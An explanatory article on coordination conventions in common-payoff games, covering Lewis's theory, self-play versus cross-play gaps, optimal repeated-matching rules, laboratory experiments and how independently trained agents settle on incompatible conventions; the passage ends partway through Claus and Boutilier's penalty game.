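# Coordination failures and matched conventions in Overcooked-AI and repeated matrix games

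## Common-payoff games, conventions and unfamiliar partners

A common-payoff game is a game in which every player receives the same reward, so nobody can gain at another player's expense. Players still fail at these games, often because more than one way of playing works. Two drivers approaching each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Each rule is a convention, meaning one of several ways to coordinate, and it works only if both players follow it. Researchers who train cooperative AI agents study what happens when agents with different conventions meet. They often use repeated matrix games, in which two players choose from a short list of actions each round, and Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

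### The matching game

The smallest example has two players and two actions, A and B. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the number in the table for the pair of actions they chose.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player plays B** | 0 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a game between two people who want to have dinner together and do not mind whether they eat at Luigi's or Fabio's. In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, Boutilier (1996) describes two agents that move left or right and score only if they end up in the same place.

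In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both players choosing A is one equilibrium and both choosing B is another, and each is worth 1. In a third, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. Either action earns 0.5 on average against a partner who does this, so neither player can gain by switching. Boutilier points out that this equilibrium is worth only half as much as the others, so a team can be in equilibrium and still play badly.

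Knowing the equilibria does not tell a player which one to aim for. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis worked out what the player would need to know. A is the better choice if the player is more than 50% confident that the partner will choose A, but the partner's choice depends on the same kind of estimate about the player. The player can try to reconstruct the partner's reasoning, which includes the partner's reconstruction of the player's reasoning, and so on. Each further step only carries forward the expectation the player started with, and this game provides no starting expectation. A and B differ only in their labels, so any argument for one action is an equally good argument for the other.

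In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory that aimed to pick out an equilibrium by reasoning alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's solution to the restaurant game is for each diner to choose at random. Two perfectly rational diners who follow it will therefore miss each other half the time.

People often do better by using information that the payoffs leave out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis calls an option that stands out in this way "salient", and he treats precedent as one important source of salience. People who met somewhere yesterday, for example, go back there today. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that salience alone gives nobody a reason to act, since a player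 still needs grounds to think the partner will choose the salient option. Her objection has some force for software, because two programs that learned the game separately have no shared precedent, and what stands out to one may not stand out to the other.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis's account of convention is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). In his first version, a regularity in a group's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The later version adds that all of this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on) and that the members have roughly the same preferences about how everyone acts. It also requires an alternative regularity, incompatible with the actual one,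 that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had been following it. This alternative makes the convention arbitrary. Eating is a regularity but not a convention, because no alternative would have served as well.

Lewis's definition of a convention does not require an agreement. He borrows David Hume's example of two people in a rowing boat who fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything.

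Partners can coordinate without doing the same thing. When a telephone call drops, one party has to call back while the other waits, and if both call or both wait they stay cut off. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange cut off local calls after three minutes, residents settled on a rule that the original caller would ring again. *Convention for One* classes such cases separately as complementary coordination games, and gives the example of dancers, one of whom must step forward as the other steps back. Lewis thought the difference was only in how the actions are described. If the actions are "call back if you placed the call" and "call back if you received it", the two parties succeed when they pick the same one. The matching game therefore also covers the division of labour in a kitchen, where one cook might fetch ingredients while the other serves.

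### A definition for trained agents

Lewis's conditions concern what people expect and prefer. A trained agent may have no expectations that anyone can inspect, so researchers instead measure how the agent acts and what its team scores.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every history the agent might have observed. Two examples are "always A" and "start with A, then repeat the partner's last action". An episode is one run of the task, such as ten rounds of the matching game. The return is the total reward in an episode, though researchers often give later rewards somewhat less weight, which is called discounting. Six matches in ten rounds give an undiscounted return of 6. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it was trained with. If J(π, π′) is the expected return when policy π plays with policy π′, the self-play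 return of π is J(π, π).

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, a paper on training agents to work with partners who may themselves adapt, define conventions as sets of policies that satisfy two inequalities. For two policies in the same convention,

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and for two policies from different conventions,

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

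where ε is a small number, possibly zero, and δ is larger than ε. In words: partners who share a convention do about as well together as the weaker of them does in self-play, and partners from different conventions fall short of that mark by a clear margin. Since the yardstick is the weaker partner's score, a clumsy follower of a convention does not count as incompatible merely because it drags a better one down.

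A single round of the matching game is enough to check this. The table gives expected returns for four policies, including "mostly A", which plays A nine times in ten. The figures are illustrative calculations.

| | Always A | Mostly A | Always B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Mostly A** | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Always B** | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Coin toss** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

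"Always A" and "mostly A" score 0.9 together. This is higher than 0.82, the lower of their self-play returns, so they satisfy the first inequality even when ε is zero. "Always A" and "always B" score 0 together, which is 1 below the lower of their self-play returns. "Mostly A" and "always B" score 0.1 together, which is 0.72 below the lower of theirs. Any δ above zero and up to 0.72 therefore puts "always A" and "mostly A" in one convention and "always B" in another.

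The coin-tosser cannot satisfy the second inequality, whichever convention we assign it to, because it scores 0.5 with every partner, including itself, and so never falls short of its self-play return. This seems right for a player that follows no convention.

"Always A" and "always B" earn identical returns in self-play but score zero together, so self-play testing cannot reveal the problem. Sriraman and colleagues make the same point about conventions in general. They also concede that policies from real training runs may not divide so cleanly into compatible groups. One policy may coordinate with a second, and the second with a third, while the first and third fail to coordinate. The definition is an idealisation, and pairing trained agents with each other tests whether they fit it.

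### Meeting a stranger

Cross-play tests how well agents that were trained separately work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that meet in something like a corridor and must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or swerving right, and robots from the same run never collide. Robots from different runs crash half the time. If a safe pass counts as 1 and a crash as 0, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0.5. The self-play/cross-play gap, which is the first score minus the second, is therefore 0.5.

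Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner without having trained or practiced together. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues set out the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Later papers word the definition slightly differently. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) requires partners to be trained independently and not to adapt to each other at test time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) adds that the agents may not communicate during training or use recordings of particular partners' behavior. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) gives a stricter definition in which the partner must also have been preparing for zero-shot coordination, so a robot and a passer-by would not qualify.

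Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of working with unfamiliar teammates, regardless of how those teammates learned their habits. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations* reports that agents trained to avoid arbitrary conventions do well with partners trained the same way but fail with partners who use conventions. Tests with people fit the looser sense of zero-shot coordination, because people bring their own conventions.

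Partners also differ in how many conventions they can use. Sriraman and colleagues describe two strangers who each speak several languages, some of them shared, and have to find one to work in. Someone who speaks only Welsh is a fixed partner, who keeps to one convention, while someone who also speaks French and English is an adaptive partner, who can switch among several.

A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners. The best response to "always A" is to play A. With a partner who is equally likely to be "always A" or "always B", no policy averages more than 0.5 in a single round. Over many rounds, the best response is to watch what the partner does and match it, which loses little beyond the payoff missed while finding out which action the partner plays.

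### Why unexpected moves hurt in common-payoff games

Programs trained through self-play have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, even though those opponents were unfamiliar to them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Overcooked-AI, uses two small game trees to explain how common-payoff games differ from these competitive ones. In each tree, an AI goes left or right, and then a human does.

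One tree is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The AI rates each move by the payoff it would get after the human's most damaging reply. Going right rates highest, because the worst reply, left, still leaves the AI with 3. The human mistakenly goes right instead, and the AI gets 7. The AI had planned for the worst reply, so any other reply gives it at least 3.

In the common-payoff tree, the AI goes left because it expects the human to choose the reply that gives them both 8. The human goes left instead, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. The AI's forecast was the highest payoff any human reply could give after its move, so an unexpected reply can never yield more than the forecast and may yield much less.

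A further advantage of two-player zero-sum games is that their equilibria are interchangeable. A player who follows one equilibrium against an opponent who follows another still gets the same expected result, whereas players who follow different equilibria in the matching game get nothing. The guarantee assumes that the zero-sum player planned for the worst case. A poker program that instead tries to exploit a particular weakness can lose heavily if its opponent doesn't have that weakness.

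The human in the common-payoff tree makes a mistake, but a partner's move can be surprising without being a mistake. Carroll and colleagues also mention agents trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. Those agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person who misses that message hasn't played badly, because she never learned the code. The team's score still drops, as it does when a player makes a mistake.

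### Mismatch, inferior conventions and incompetence

A low score can therefore have quite different causes. One is mismatched conventions, where each partner does well with its own kind but the pair does badly together. The swerving robots are a pure case, because neither needs to drive better and one of them switching sides would fix the problem. This failure shows up as a gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

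Partners can also share a convention that is worse than an available alternative. Lewis uses Rousseau's example of hunters who could catch a stag together but always split up to catch rabbits. He counts rabbit-catching as a convention because nobody gains by going after the stag alone. The philosopher Seumas Miller disagrees, arguing that a rabbit-catcher does not care what the others hunt. This objection mostly does not arise in a common-payoff game, where a mismatch lowers the payoff for both players.

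In another of Lewis's examples, rational players can keep using an inferior convention. Both players receive 3 if they match on the better action and 1 if they match on the worse one. If a player tries the better action while the partner sticks to the worse one, both lose 26, and the opposite mismatch gives 0. A player who is 80% sure that the partner will choose the better action should still choose the worse one, because the better one yields −2.8 on average and the worse one 0.2. The player should try the better action only if more than 90% sure. Agents from different training runs that all settled on the worse action would score 1 in both self-play and cross-play. There would be no gap between the two scores, and the loss of 2 a round would appear only in a comparison with the best achievable score.

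An agent is simply incompetent if it scores low with every partner, including copies of itself, like the coin-tosser or a robot that cannot steer. When the partner is incompetent, a fair test compares the agent's score with what the best response to that partner would earn. If the best response earns only 5 with a clumsy cook, an agent that earns 5 with the same cook has not failed to coordinate.

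Self-play can also fail to reveal incompetence. An agent may be skilled in every situation its training partner brings about but helpless in one that arises only from an unfamiliar partner's habits. It would then score high in self-play and low in cross-play, the same pattern that mismatched conventions produce, even if the two agents' conventions didn't conflict.

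## What a shared convention is worth in a repeated matrix game

Matrix games take almost no skill, since choosing action 5 is as easy as choosing action 2. When two sensible players score badly, it is usually because they never settled on the same action. This makes it possible to calculate what a convention is worth.

In an example game, two players choose among eight actions in each of 20 rounds. Both score 1 point when they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and each sees the other's choice after every round. The scores given for this game are illustrative calculations.

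### Partners who never adjust

Two fixed partners who share a convention, such as "always 3", match in every round and score 20. If one plays "always 3" and the other "always 7", they score 0 however many rounds they play. Partners who choose at random in every round match one time in eight, so they average 2.5 points.

Suppose many agents have each picked up one of the eight conventions by chance, and a tester pairs them off. One pair in eight scores 20 and the rest score 0, for an average of 2.5, the same as for random players. Each of these agents scores 20 in self-play, so the self-play/cross-play gap is 17.5. To tell rigid agents from random ones, the tester has to look at individual pairs, because rigid pairs score either 20 or 0, while most random pairs score between 1 and 4.

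### Wait or move

Partners who can adjust to each other need very little help from a prior convention. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) studies a rule called "wait or move". Each player starts with a random action. After a mismatch, each player either repeats their own action or copies their partner's, with equal probability. If one player chose 3 and the other chose 7, the next round has four equally likely outcomes.

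| | Partner repeats 7 | Partner copies 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player repeats 3** | Miss | Match on 3 |
| **Player copies 7** | Match on 7 | Miss |

The players mismatch again if both wait or both move, because moving together only swaps their actions. They match if only one moves, so each new round has a 1 in 2 chance of success. After a mismatch, the players therefore need two more rounds on average to match.

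With m actions, the players match in the opening round with probability 1/m. Otherwise they have used up one round and need two more on average, which makes three. The expected round of the first match is therefore

(1/m) × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3 = 3 − 2/m

For eight actions, this is 2.75. The players miss 1.75 rounds on average, and if they keep repeating the action that worked, they score about 18.25 out of 20. (The exact figure is higher by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point, because the game ends after 20 rounds even if they are still missing.)

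Agreeing on an action in advance helps partners who adapt well much less than it helps fixed partners. It would raise these players from 18.25 to 20, a gain of 1.75 points, but it would raise two fixed partners with randomly chosen conventions from 2.5 to 20, a gain of 17.5 points.

The number of possible conventions hardly affects how long players take to match. With 100 actions, the first match comes after 2.98 rounds on average, and the average stays below three however many actions there are. The length of the game has a much larger effect on the share of points lost. Without a prior convention, wait-or-move players lose an average of 0.875 of the one point available in a one-round game, about a third of the points in a five-round game, and less than 2% in a hundred-round game.

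Searching for a convention by trial and error makes sense only when the penalty for a mismatch is small. If every mismatch lost the pair 20 points, as a collision between two cars might, the 1.75 expected mismatches would lose them 35 points and leave them with an average score of −16.75.

### Adapting badly

Adapting to a partner isn't enough by itself to ensure coordination. A "copier", who always repeats the partner's last action, does better than a wait-or-move player when the partner is fixed, because the copier matches from the second round onward. But two copiers who mismatch keep swapping actions until the game ends. The table gives average scores over 20 rounds when each player's opening action is random.

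| | Fixed | Copier | Wait or move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 2.5 | 19.125 | 18.25 |
| **Copier** | 19.125 | 2.5 | 18.25 |
| **Wait or move** | 18.25 | 18.25 | 18.25 |

A wait-or-move player scores 18.25 with all three partners. Whatever a fixed partner or a copier does next, the wait-or-move player has an even chance of choosing the same action. With a fixed partner, it scores 0.875 points less than a copier would, but it avoids the much larger loss that comes when two copiers meet.

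The coin toss separates two players who are following the same rule. Kuusisto and Rönnholm note that two computers using the same pseudorandom number generator might never coordinate, because they could swap actions in the same rounds. A pair would not need the coin if they had agreed on roles, for example that the older player waits and the younger one moves. They would match by the second round and average 19.125, but their agreement would itself be a convention, like the Oberlin rule about who calls back.

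Training an agent only with itself favors the rigid "always 3" policy over wait-or-move, because "always 3" scores 20 points in self-play and wait-or-move scores 18.25.

### Playing without shared labels

These calculations assume that the players have no common way of telling the eight actions apart. If both saw the same numbers, they could agree to always play 1, which would guarantee 20 points. The assumption fits players who see the actions in different orders, or programs that learned their own internal descriptions of them.

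In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) worked out how players with identical preferences should play repeated coordination games when nothing singles out an action in advance. The players have to randomize until the history of play lets them tell the actions apart. An action on which they have already matched then serves as a precedent. Haller and Crawford show that the best plan of this kind can also be an equilibrium at every stage, meaning that neither player would gain by abandoning it partway through, even after a run of misses.

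The history of play can help even after the players fail to match. Suppose there are three actions, and one player chose A while the other chose B. If both repeat their actions, they fail again, and if each copies the other, they swap actions and still don't match. But C is the only action nobody has used, which both players can see without having a name for it. If both choose C, they match in the second round. Players who follow this rule match in the first round a third of the time and in the second round otherwise, so their first match takes 1⅔ rounds on average.

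Coordinating is harder with two actions, despite the better odds in the opening round. If one player chooses A and the other chooses B, there is no third action for both to switch to. The players are also in symmetric positions, since each sees one action as "mine" and the other as "my partner's". The best they can do is choose at random whether to repeat their action or switch, which takes two rounds on average to produce a match. People face the same problem when they meet on a narrow pavement and step the same way several times in a row.

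Haller and Crawford also give examples in which players should sometimes choose an action that is bad in itself, in the hope of creating a precedent. As an illustration, suppose two indistinguishable actions, A and B, give each player 1 point on a match and 0 on a mismatch. A recognizable third action, C, gives both players 0.4 if only one chooses it and nothing if both do. In a single round, tossing a coin between A and B is always better than choosing C. But if one player chooses C while the other chooses A, they can now tell A from B because A was played alongside C, and both can choose A from then on. Over a long game, players who use only A and B lose 1 point on average before they settle. If each instead plays C one time in five until they settle, the average loss falls to about 0.86.

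### The fastest rules

Haller and Crawford identified the best ways to play with two and three actions. They also observed, without proving it, that something equivalent to wait-or-move is best with six. Kuusisto and Rönnholm gave proofs for two players and any number of actions. They consider only rules that ignore the names of the actions and players, since otherwise a rule could specify the winning action.

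Besides wait-or-move, they study "loop avoidance", a rule under which players avoid any choice that might leave them in essentially the same position as before. When the number of actions is odd, this means choosing at random among the actions that neither player has used. The table shows the shortest possible average time to a first match, the rule that achieves it, and the number of rounds within which some rule can guarantee a match.

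| Actions | Best average (rounds) | Best rule on average | Guaranteed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait or move | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1.67 | Loop avoidance | 2 rounds |
| 4 | 2.5 | Many rules tie | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2.33 | Loop avoidance | 3 rounds |
| 6 | 2.67 | Wait or move | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2.71 | Wait or move | 4 rounds |
| 8 | 2.75 | Wait or move | No guarantee |

The best rule changes because unused actions become less helpful as their number grows. Suppose players in the eight-action game have just missed for the first time, leaving two used actions and six unused ones. There are three ways the next round can go:

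- Both choose a used action. They match half the time and are otherwise back where they were, so they need two rounds on average.
- One chooses a used action and the other an unused one. They miss, but the newly used action is now unlike all the others, and both can choose it in the following round. They need exactly two rounds.
- Both choose an unused action. They match one time in six, and otherwise they need at least 1.5 more rounds on average, which makes at least 2.25 in all.

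No mixture of these averages fewer than two rounds, and only sticking to used actions reaches two against a partner who follows the same rule. With five actions, three are unused after the first miss. If both players choose only from those three, they match a third of the time, and otherwise one unused action remains for the next round. This takes 1.67 rounds on average, so the unused actions are the better choice. With four actions, all three possibilities take two rounds on average, so infinitely many rules tie for best.

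No rule can guarantee a match when the number of actions is even. Eight actions, for example, can be sorted into four pairs. If one player might choose an action, the other might choose its pair-mate, because the rule treats the two players and the two actions alike. The same can happen in every later round. With an odd number, one action has no pair-mate, and players who work through the unused actions must eventually match on it. A team that cares most about its worst case would therefore use loop avoidance with seven actions and be sure of a match by round four, although it would take three rounds on average instead of 2.71.

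Kuusisto and Rönnholm also studied games in which players can score with some pairs of different actions, as well as by matching. Wait-or-move takes fewer than three rounds on average in every two-player game where a round is either won or lost. The plain matching game is the slowest of these games to solve at every size except three actions.

### Why uniqueness matters

Two rules for finding a convention can each be the best possible and still fail if the players follow different ones, so the players also need a convention about which rule to use. Suppose one player in the three-action game follows loop avoidance and the other follows wait-or-move. After a mismatch on A and B, the first plays C and the second plays A or B, so they are certain to mismatch again.

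Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this a meta-coordination problem and argue that it disappears where only one rule is optimal. They prove that the rule that is fastest on average is unique for every number of actions above one except four. They suggest that rational players should therefore arrive at it independently. This is partly a reply to the economists Goyal and Janssen, who argued in 1996 that individual rationality is not enough for players to learn to coordinate in Haller and Crawford's setting. Kuusisto and Rönnholm agree with them about games in which several rules tie.

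The reply works only if the players have the same aim and know that they do. With seven actions, a player who wants the shortest average time and a player who wants a guarantee would rationally follow different rules. Each would also have to expect the other to do the mathematics. The copier in the eight-action game is a sensible player who expects a fixed partner, and two such players can fail to match for 20 rounds.

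Even players who follow the same broad strategy may need a further convention. In one of Kuusisto and Rönnholm's examples, one player chooses A and then B, while the partner chooses B and then C. All three actions then have distinct histories, and the players could be sure of a match in the next round by both choosing any one of them, but nothing in the game determines which one.

### People use labels

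People in laboratory experiments usually share labels and use them to coordinate. Schelling tested this informally by asking people where they would meet in New York. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied focal points in the laboratory in *The Nature of Salience*, using pure coordination games in which every successful match pays the same, so players can fail only by mismatching. They and later experimenters found that people coordinate very well when one label stands out.

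The labels can be as plain as numbers. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment in which groups of nine people each chose a number from 1 to 7. Players earned less the further their number was from the group's median. They earned exactly as much if everyone chose 2 as if everyone chose 6, and they appeared to use the numbers themselves to coordinate.

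If one action in the eight-action game stands out as a focal point, so that each player opens with it, say, 70% of the time and splits the remaining 30% equally among the other seven, the players match in the opening round about 50% of the time instead of 12.5%. This quadruples the average score in a one-round game. Over 20 rounds of wait-or-move, it raises the average only from 18.25 to about 19, because the players would soon have found a match anyway.

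### Large groups settle on a poor convention

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known laboratory case of an inferior convention. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose an "effort" from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After each round, the experimenters announced only the lowest effort.

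Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same number, from 1 to 7, was an equilibrium. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. This was not a common-payoff game, because students who chose different numbers earned different amounts, but nobody could gain at the others' expense, and everybody did best when all chose 7.

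The students' first choices varied widely, then fell. According to Crawford, 72% of the students reached the lowest effort within ten rounds, and it was the most common choice in round ten of every session. The researchers then made effort free, so choosing 7 could never lower a student's payoff. 84% chose it at once, and 96% had chosen it by the fifth round. When the researchers restored the cost of effort, 84% of the students reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

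The results with free effort make incompetence an unlikely explanation, since the students evidently understood what high effort was for. Their early rounds contained mismatches, but they settled on a shared convention that paid little more than half of what was available. As in Lewis's example of an inferior convention, comparing self-play and cross-play scores would not reveal the loss.

The size of the group helps to explain the result. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only if the chance that everybody else chooses 7 is above 50%. With one partner, it is enough to be slightly more than 50% confident in that partner. With 14 others who decide independently, the student must be more than 95% confident in each of them. (These percentages are illustrative calculations from the experiment's payoffs.)

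Van Huyck and his colleagues concluded that the best-paying equilibrium was "an extremely unlikely outcome" (quoted in Castro, 2023, *Learning coordination through new actions*). This fits their large groups but is too sweeping for pairs. Crawford observes that most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in a small group. Pairs in matrix games and two-cook kitchens therefore face less of this particular danger, though they can still settle on a poor convention if a better one requires both agents to change at once.

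### Merging groups with private codes

Weber and Camerer's *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003) reported an experiment that directly produced mismatched conventions. Two people received the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one of them, the "manager", learned which eight pictures to pick and in what order, and had to describe them so the "employee" could pick them too. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

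Each pair played 20 rounds, taking turns as manager. Over the rounds, their long descriptions shrank to private codes. One pair started by describing three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and after several rounds just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time per round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 48 seconds in round 20.

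Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs. For ten more rounds, a manager from one pair described the pictures to their old partner and to a newcomer from the other pair at the same time. The average time had been 52 seconds in the five rounds before the merger, and it jumped to 130. It was 111 seconds over the first five merged rounds and 61 over the last five. Performance fell in all 11 sessions.

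To check whether three people are slower than two, the experimenters ran five control sessions in which groups of three worked together from the beginning. Those groups were as fast as the pairs. The merged groups also had a permanent manager, whereas the pairs had taken turns managing, so the experimenters ran extra sessions with a permanent manager throughout. These gave the same results.

This is close to a pure case of mismatched conventions, because both pairs had been fast with their own codes, but the codes failed between members of different pairs. In the first merged round, the newcomer took 146 seconds. The employee who already knew the manager's code also slowed down, to 114 seconds, because the manager had to stop to explain things to the newcomer. By the fourth round, both employees took about 80 seconds.

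People are therefore adaptive partners, but they adapt much more slowly than the players in the eight-action game, where one match settles the convention. In the merged groups, the manager and the newcomer might need a new name for each of 16 pictures, and the newcomer could not always tell what the manager was looking at. One pair spent nearly a minute on a single picture because the manager kept asking for the one with the coffee mugs, while the newcomer, whose old pair had called it "cupboard in back", tried to check whether there was a cupboard. Still, the merged groups did far better from the start than complete beginners had.

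The participants underestimated how long the merged rounds would take. Before the merger, the experimenters asked them to predict the average time over the ten merged rounds and offered up to $10 for accuracy. The participants had the full record of both pairs' times. Their average prediction was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too low.

Afterward, many participants blamed each other. The newcomers had rated their old partners 6.7 out of 9 for competence at the task, but rated their new managers only 4.8. The manager and the manager's old partner recognized that the newcomer had the harder job. The old partner still rated the newcomer as less competent than the manager, even though the newcomer's original pair had been just as efficient a few minutes earlier.

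## How agents trained separately come to hold incompatible conventions

Two agents that learn the matching game together by trial and error usually end up repeating one action, and which one depends on chance. An agent can therefore learn to play "always 3" without being programmed to.

### From a lucky match to a fixed habit

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually does more of what paid off. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a simple version called Q-learning in two-player common-payoff games. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q(a), of what each action a is worth. After playing a and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way toward r:

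Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. On the next turn, the agent plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). The temperature T starts high, which makes the choices nearly random. As T falls, the agent increasingly plays the action with the highest estimate, Q(a).

Suppose two agents play the matching game with actions A and B, where a match gives a reward of 1 and a miss gives 0. Both start with estimates of 0 and a learning rate of one half. Their estimates stay at 0 until they match. Their first match happens to be on A, and they match on A again in the next two rounds. T is 0.5 after the first match and halves after each later one.

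| Matches on A so far | Estimate for A | Chance that each agent plays A | Chance that both play A | Chance that both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 53% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 95% | 91% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 99.9% | 99.8% | Under 0.001% |

After one match on A, the agents are about seven times as likely to match on A again as on B. If an agent then plays A while its partner plays B, its estimate for A falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but it still prefers A because its estimate for B is 0. Once T is low, the agents rarely try B, and an agent that tries it alone earns nothing, so its estimate for B stays at 0.

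Claus and Boutilier point out that agents that keep choosing at random will learn that each action is worth half the payoff for a match, and will never coordinate. With a falling temperature, which made their choices less random over time, their agents coordinated quickly, settling on one action in about half of the 100 trials and on the other in the rest. Agents that could also see their partner's actions, and estimated the value of each pair of actions, learned only slightly faster.

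Agents that know the payoffs can settle on a convention even sooner. Boutilier describes agents that count their partner's past moves and play the best response to the more common one. If both happen to choose "left" in the first round, each expects "left" from then on and they play it forever. If their first choices differ, each expects the partner to repeat its move, so both switch and their choices differ again. Their counts are then equal, and they choose at random once more. They therefore have an even chance of matching every other round until they succeed, so the first match comes in round three on average (an illustrative calculation).

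A computer draws its random choices from a sequence fixed by a starting number, called a seed. If a researcher runs the same training program twice with different seeds, the agents may first match by chance on a different action each time.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers test which agents are compatible by pairing every agent with every other and recording the scores in a cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is J(πᵢ, πⱼ), so the diagonal contains the self-play scores.

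The matrix below is an illustration from the eight-action game over 20 rounds. Six training runs ended on actions 3, 7, 3, 5, 3 and 7, and the matrix groups agents by action.

| | Run 1 (3) | Run 3 (3) | Run 5 (3) | Run 2 (7) | Run 6 (7) | Run 4 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (3)** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (3)** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 5 (3)** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
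| **Run 2 (7)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Run 6 (7)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Run 4 (5)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each block of high scores indicates a group of agents that share a convention. The off-diagonal (cross-play) scores average 5.3, which is 14.7 below the self-play average. The cross-play average alone does not show that three of the agents work together perfectly, or that the agent from run 4 fails with all the others.

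In a real experiment, the agents are in no particular order and their conventions aren't known beforehand. Sriraman and colleagues look for the blocks by grouping agents with similar rows, since two agents with the same convention should succeed and fail with the same partners. Their other method looks for a small set of conventions that can roughly reproduce the whole matrix. This method relies on any two agents with the same convention being compatible, which can fail when partners need different roles. For example, an agent that always calls back after a dropped call scores zero with a copy of itself but does well with an agent that always waits.

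The pattern also appears in Hanabi, a much harder game. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents on it, varying the seed and the shape of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one failing pair, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

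Self-play doesn't always lead to such a collapse. Another self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues downloaded from earlier work, scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed.

### Missing the best outcome within one training run

Two agents that train together can also fail to find the best way of playing. Claus and Boutilier designed two games to show how. The first is the climbing game, whose payoffs are easier to read in Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005), *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*

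| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A. But early in training each agent's partner chooses almost at random, and against a random partner A averages −6.3 for either player, while C averages 1.7 for the row player and 3.7 for the column player. (These averages are illustrative calculations from the table.) An independent learner, which tracks only its own actions and rewards, cannot tell that A did badly because of its partner's choices. Both agents therefore drift to C, where they earn 5.

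From there, with the partner still at C, the player does better by switching to B, which pays 6. The partner then does better by switching to B as well, which pays 7. They stop there because an agent that tries A alone earns −30.

To raise their payoff from 7 to 11, both agents have to switch from B to A at about the same time. If each still plays A instead of B one time in twenty, A earns about −28 on average, because the partner is nearly always playing B. An agent should prefer A only if it thinks the partner is at least 47% likely to play A too. As exploration declines, the partner plays A less often, and that probability falls further below 47%.

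Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has two best outcomes and a safe alternative. The penalty k is zero or negative.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Player plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player plays C** | k | 0 | 10 |

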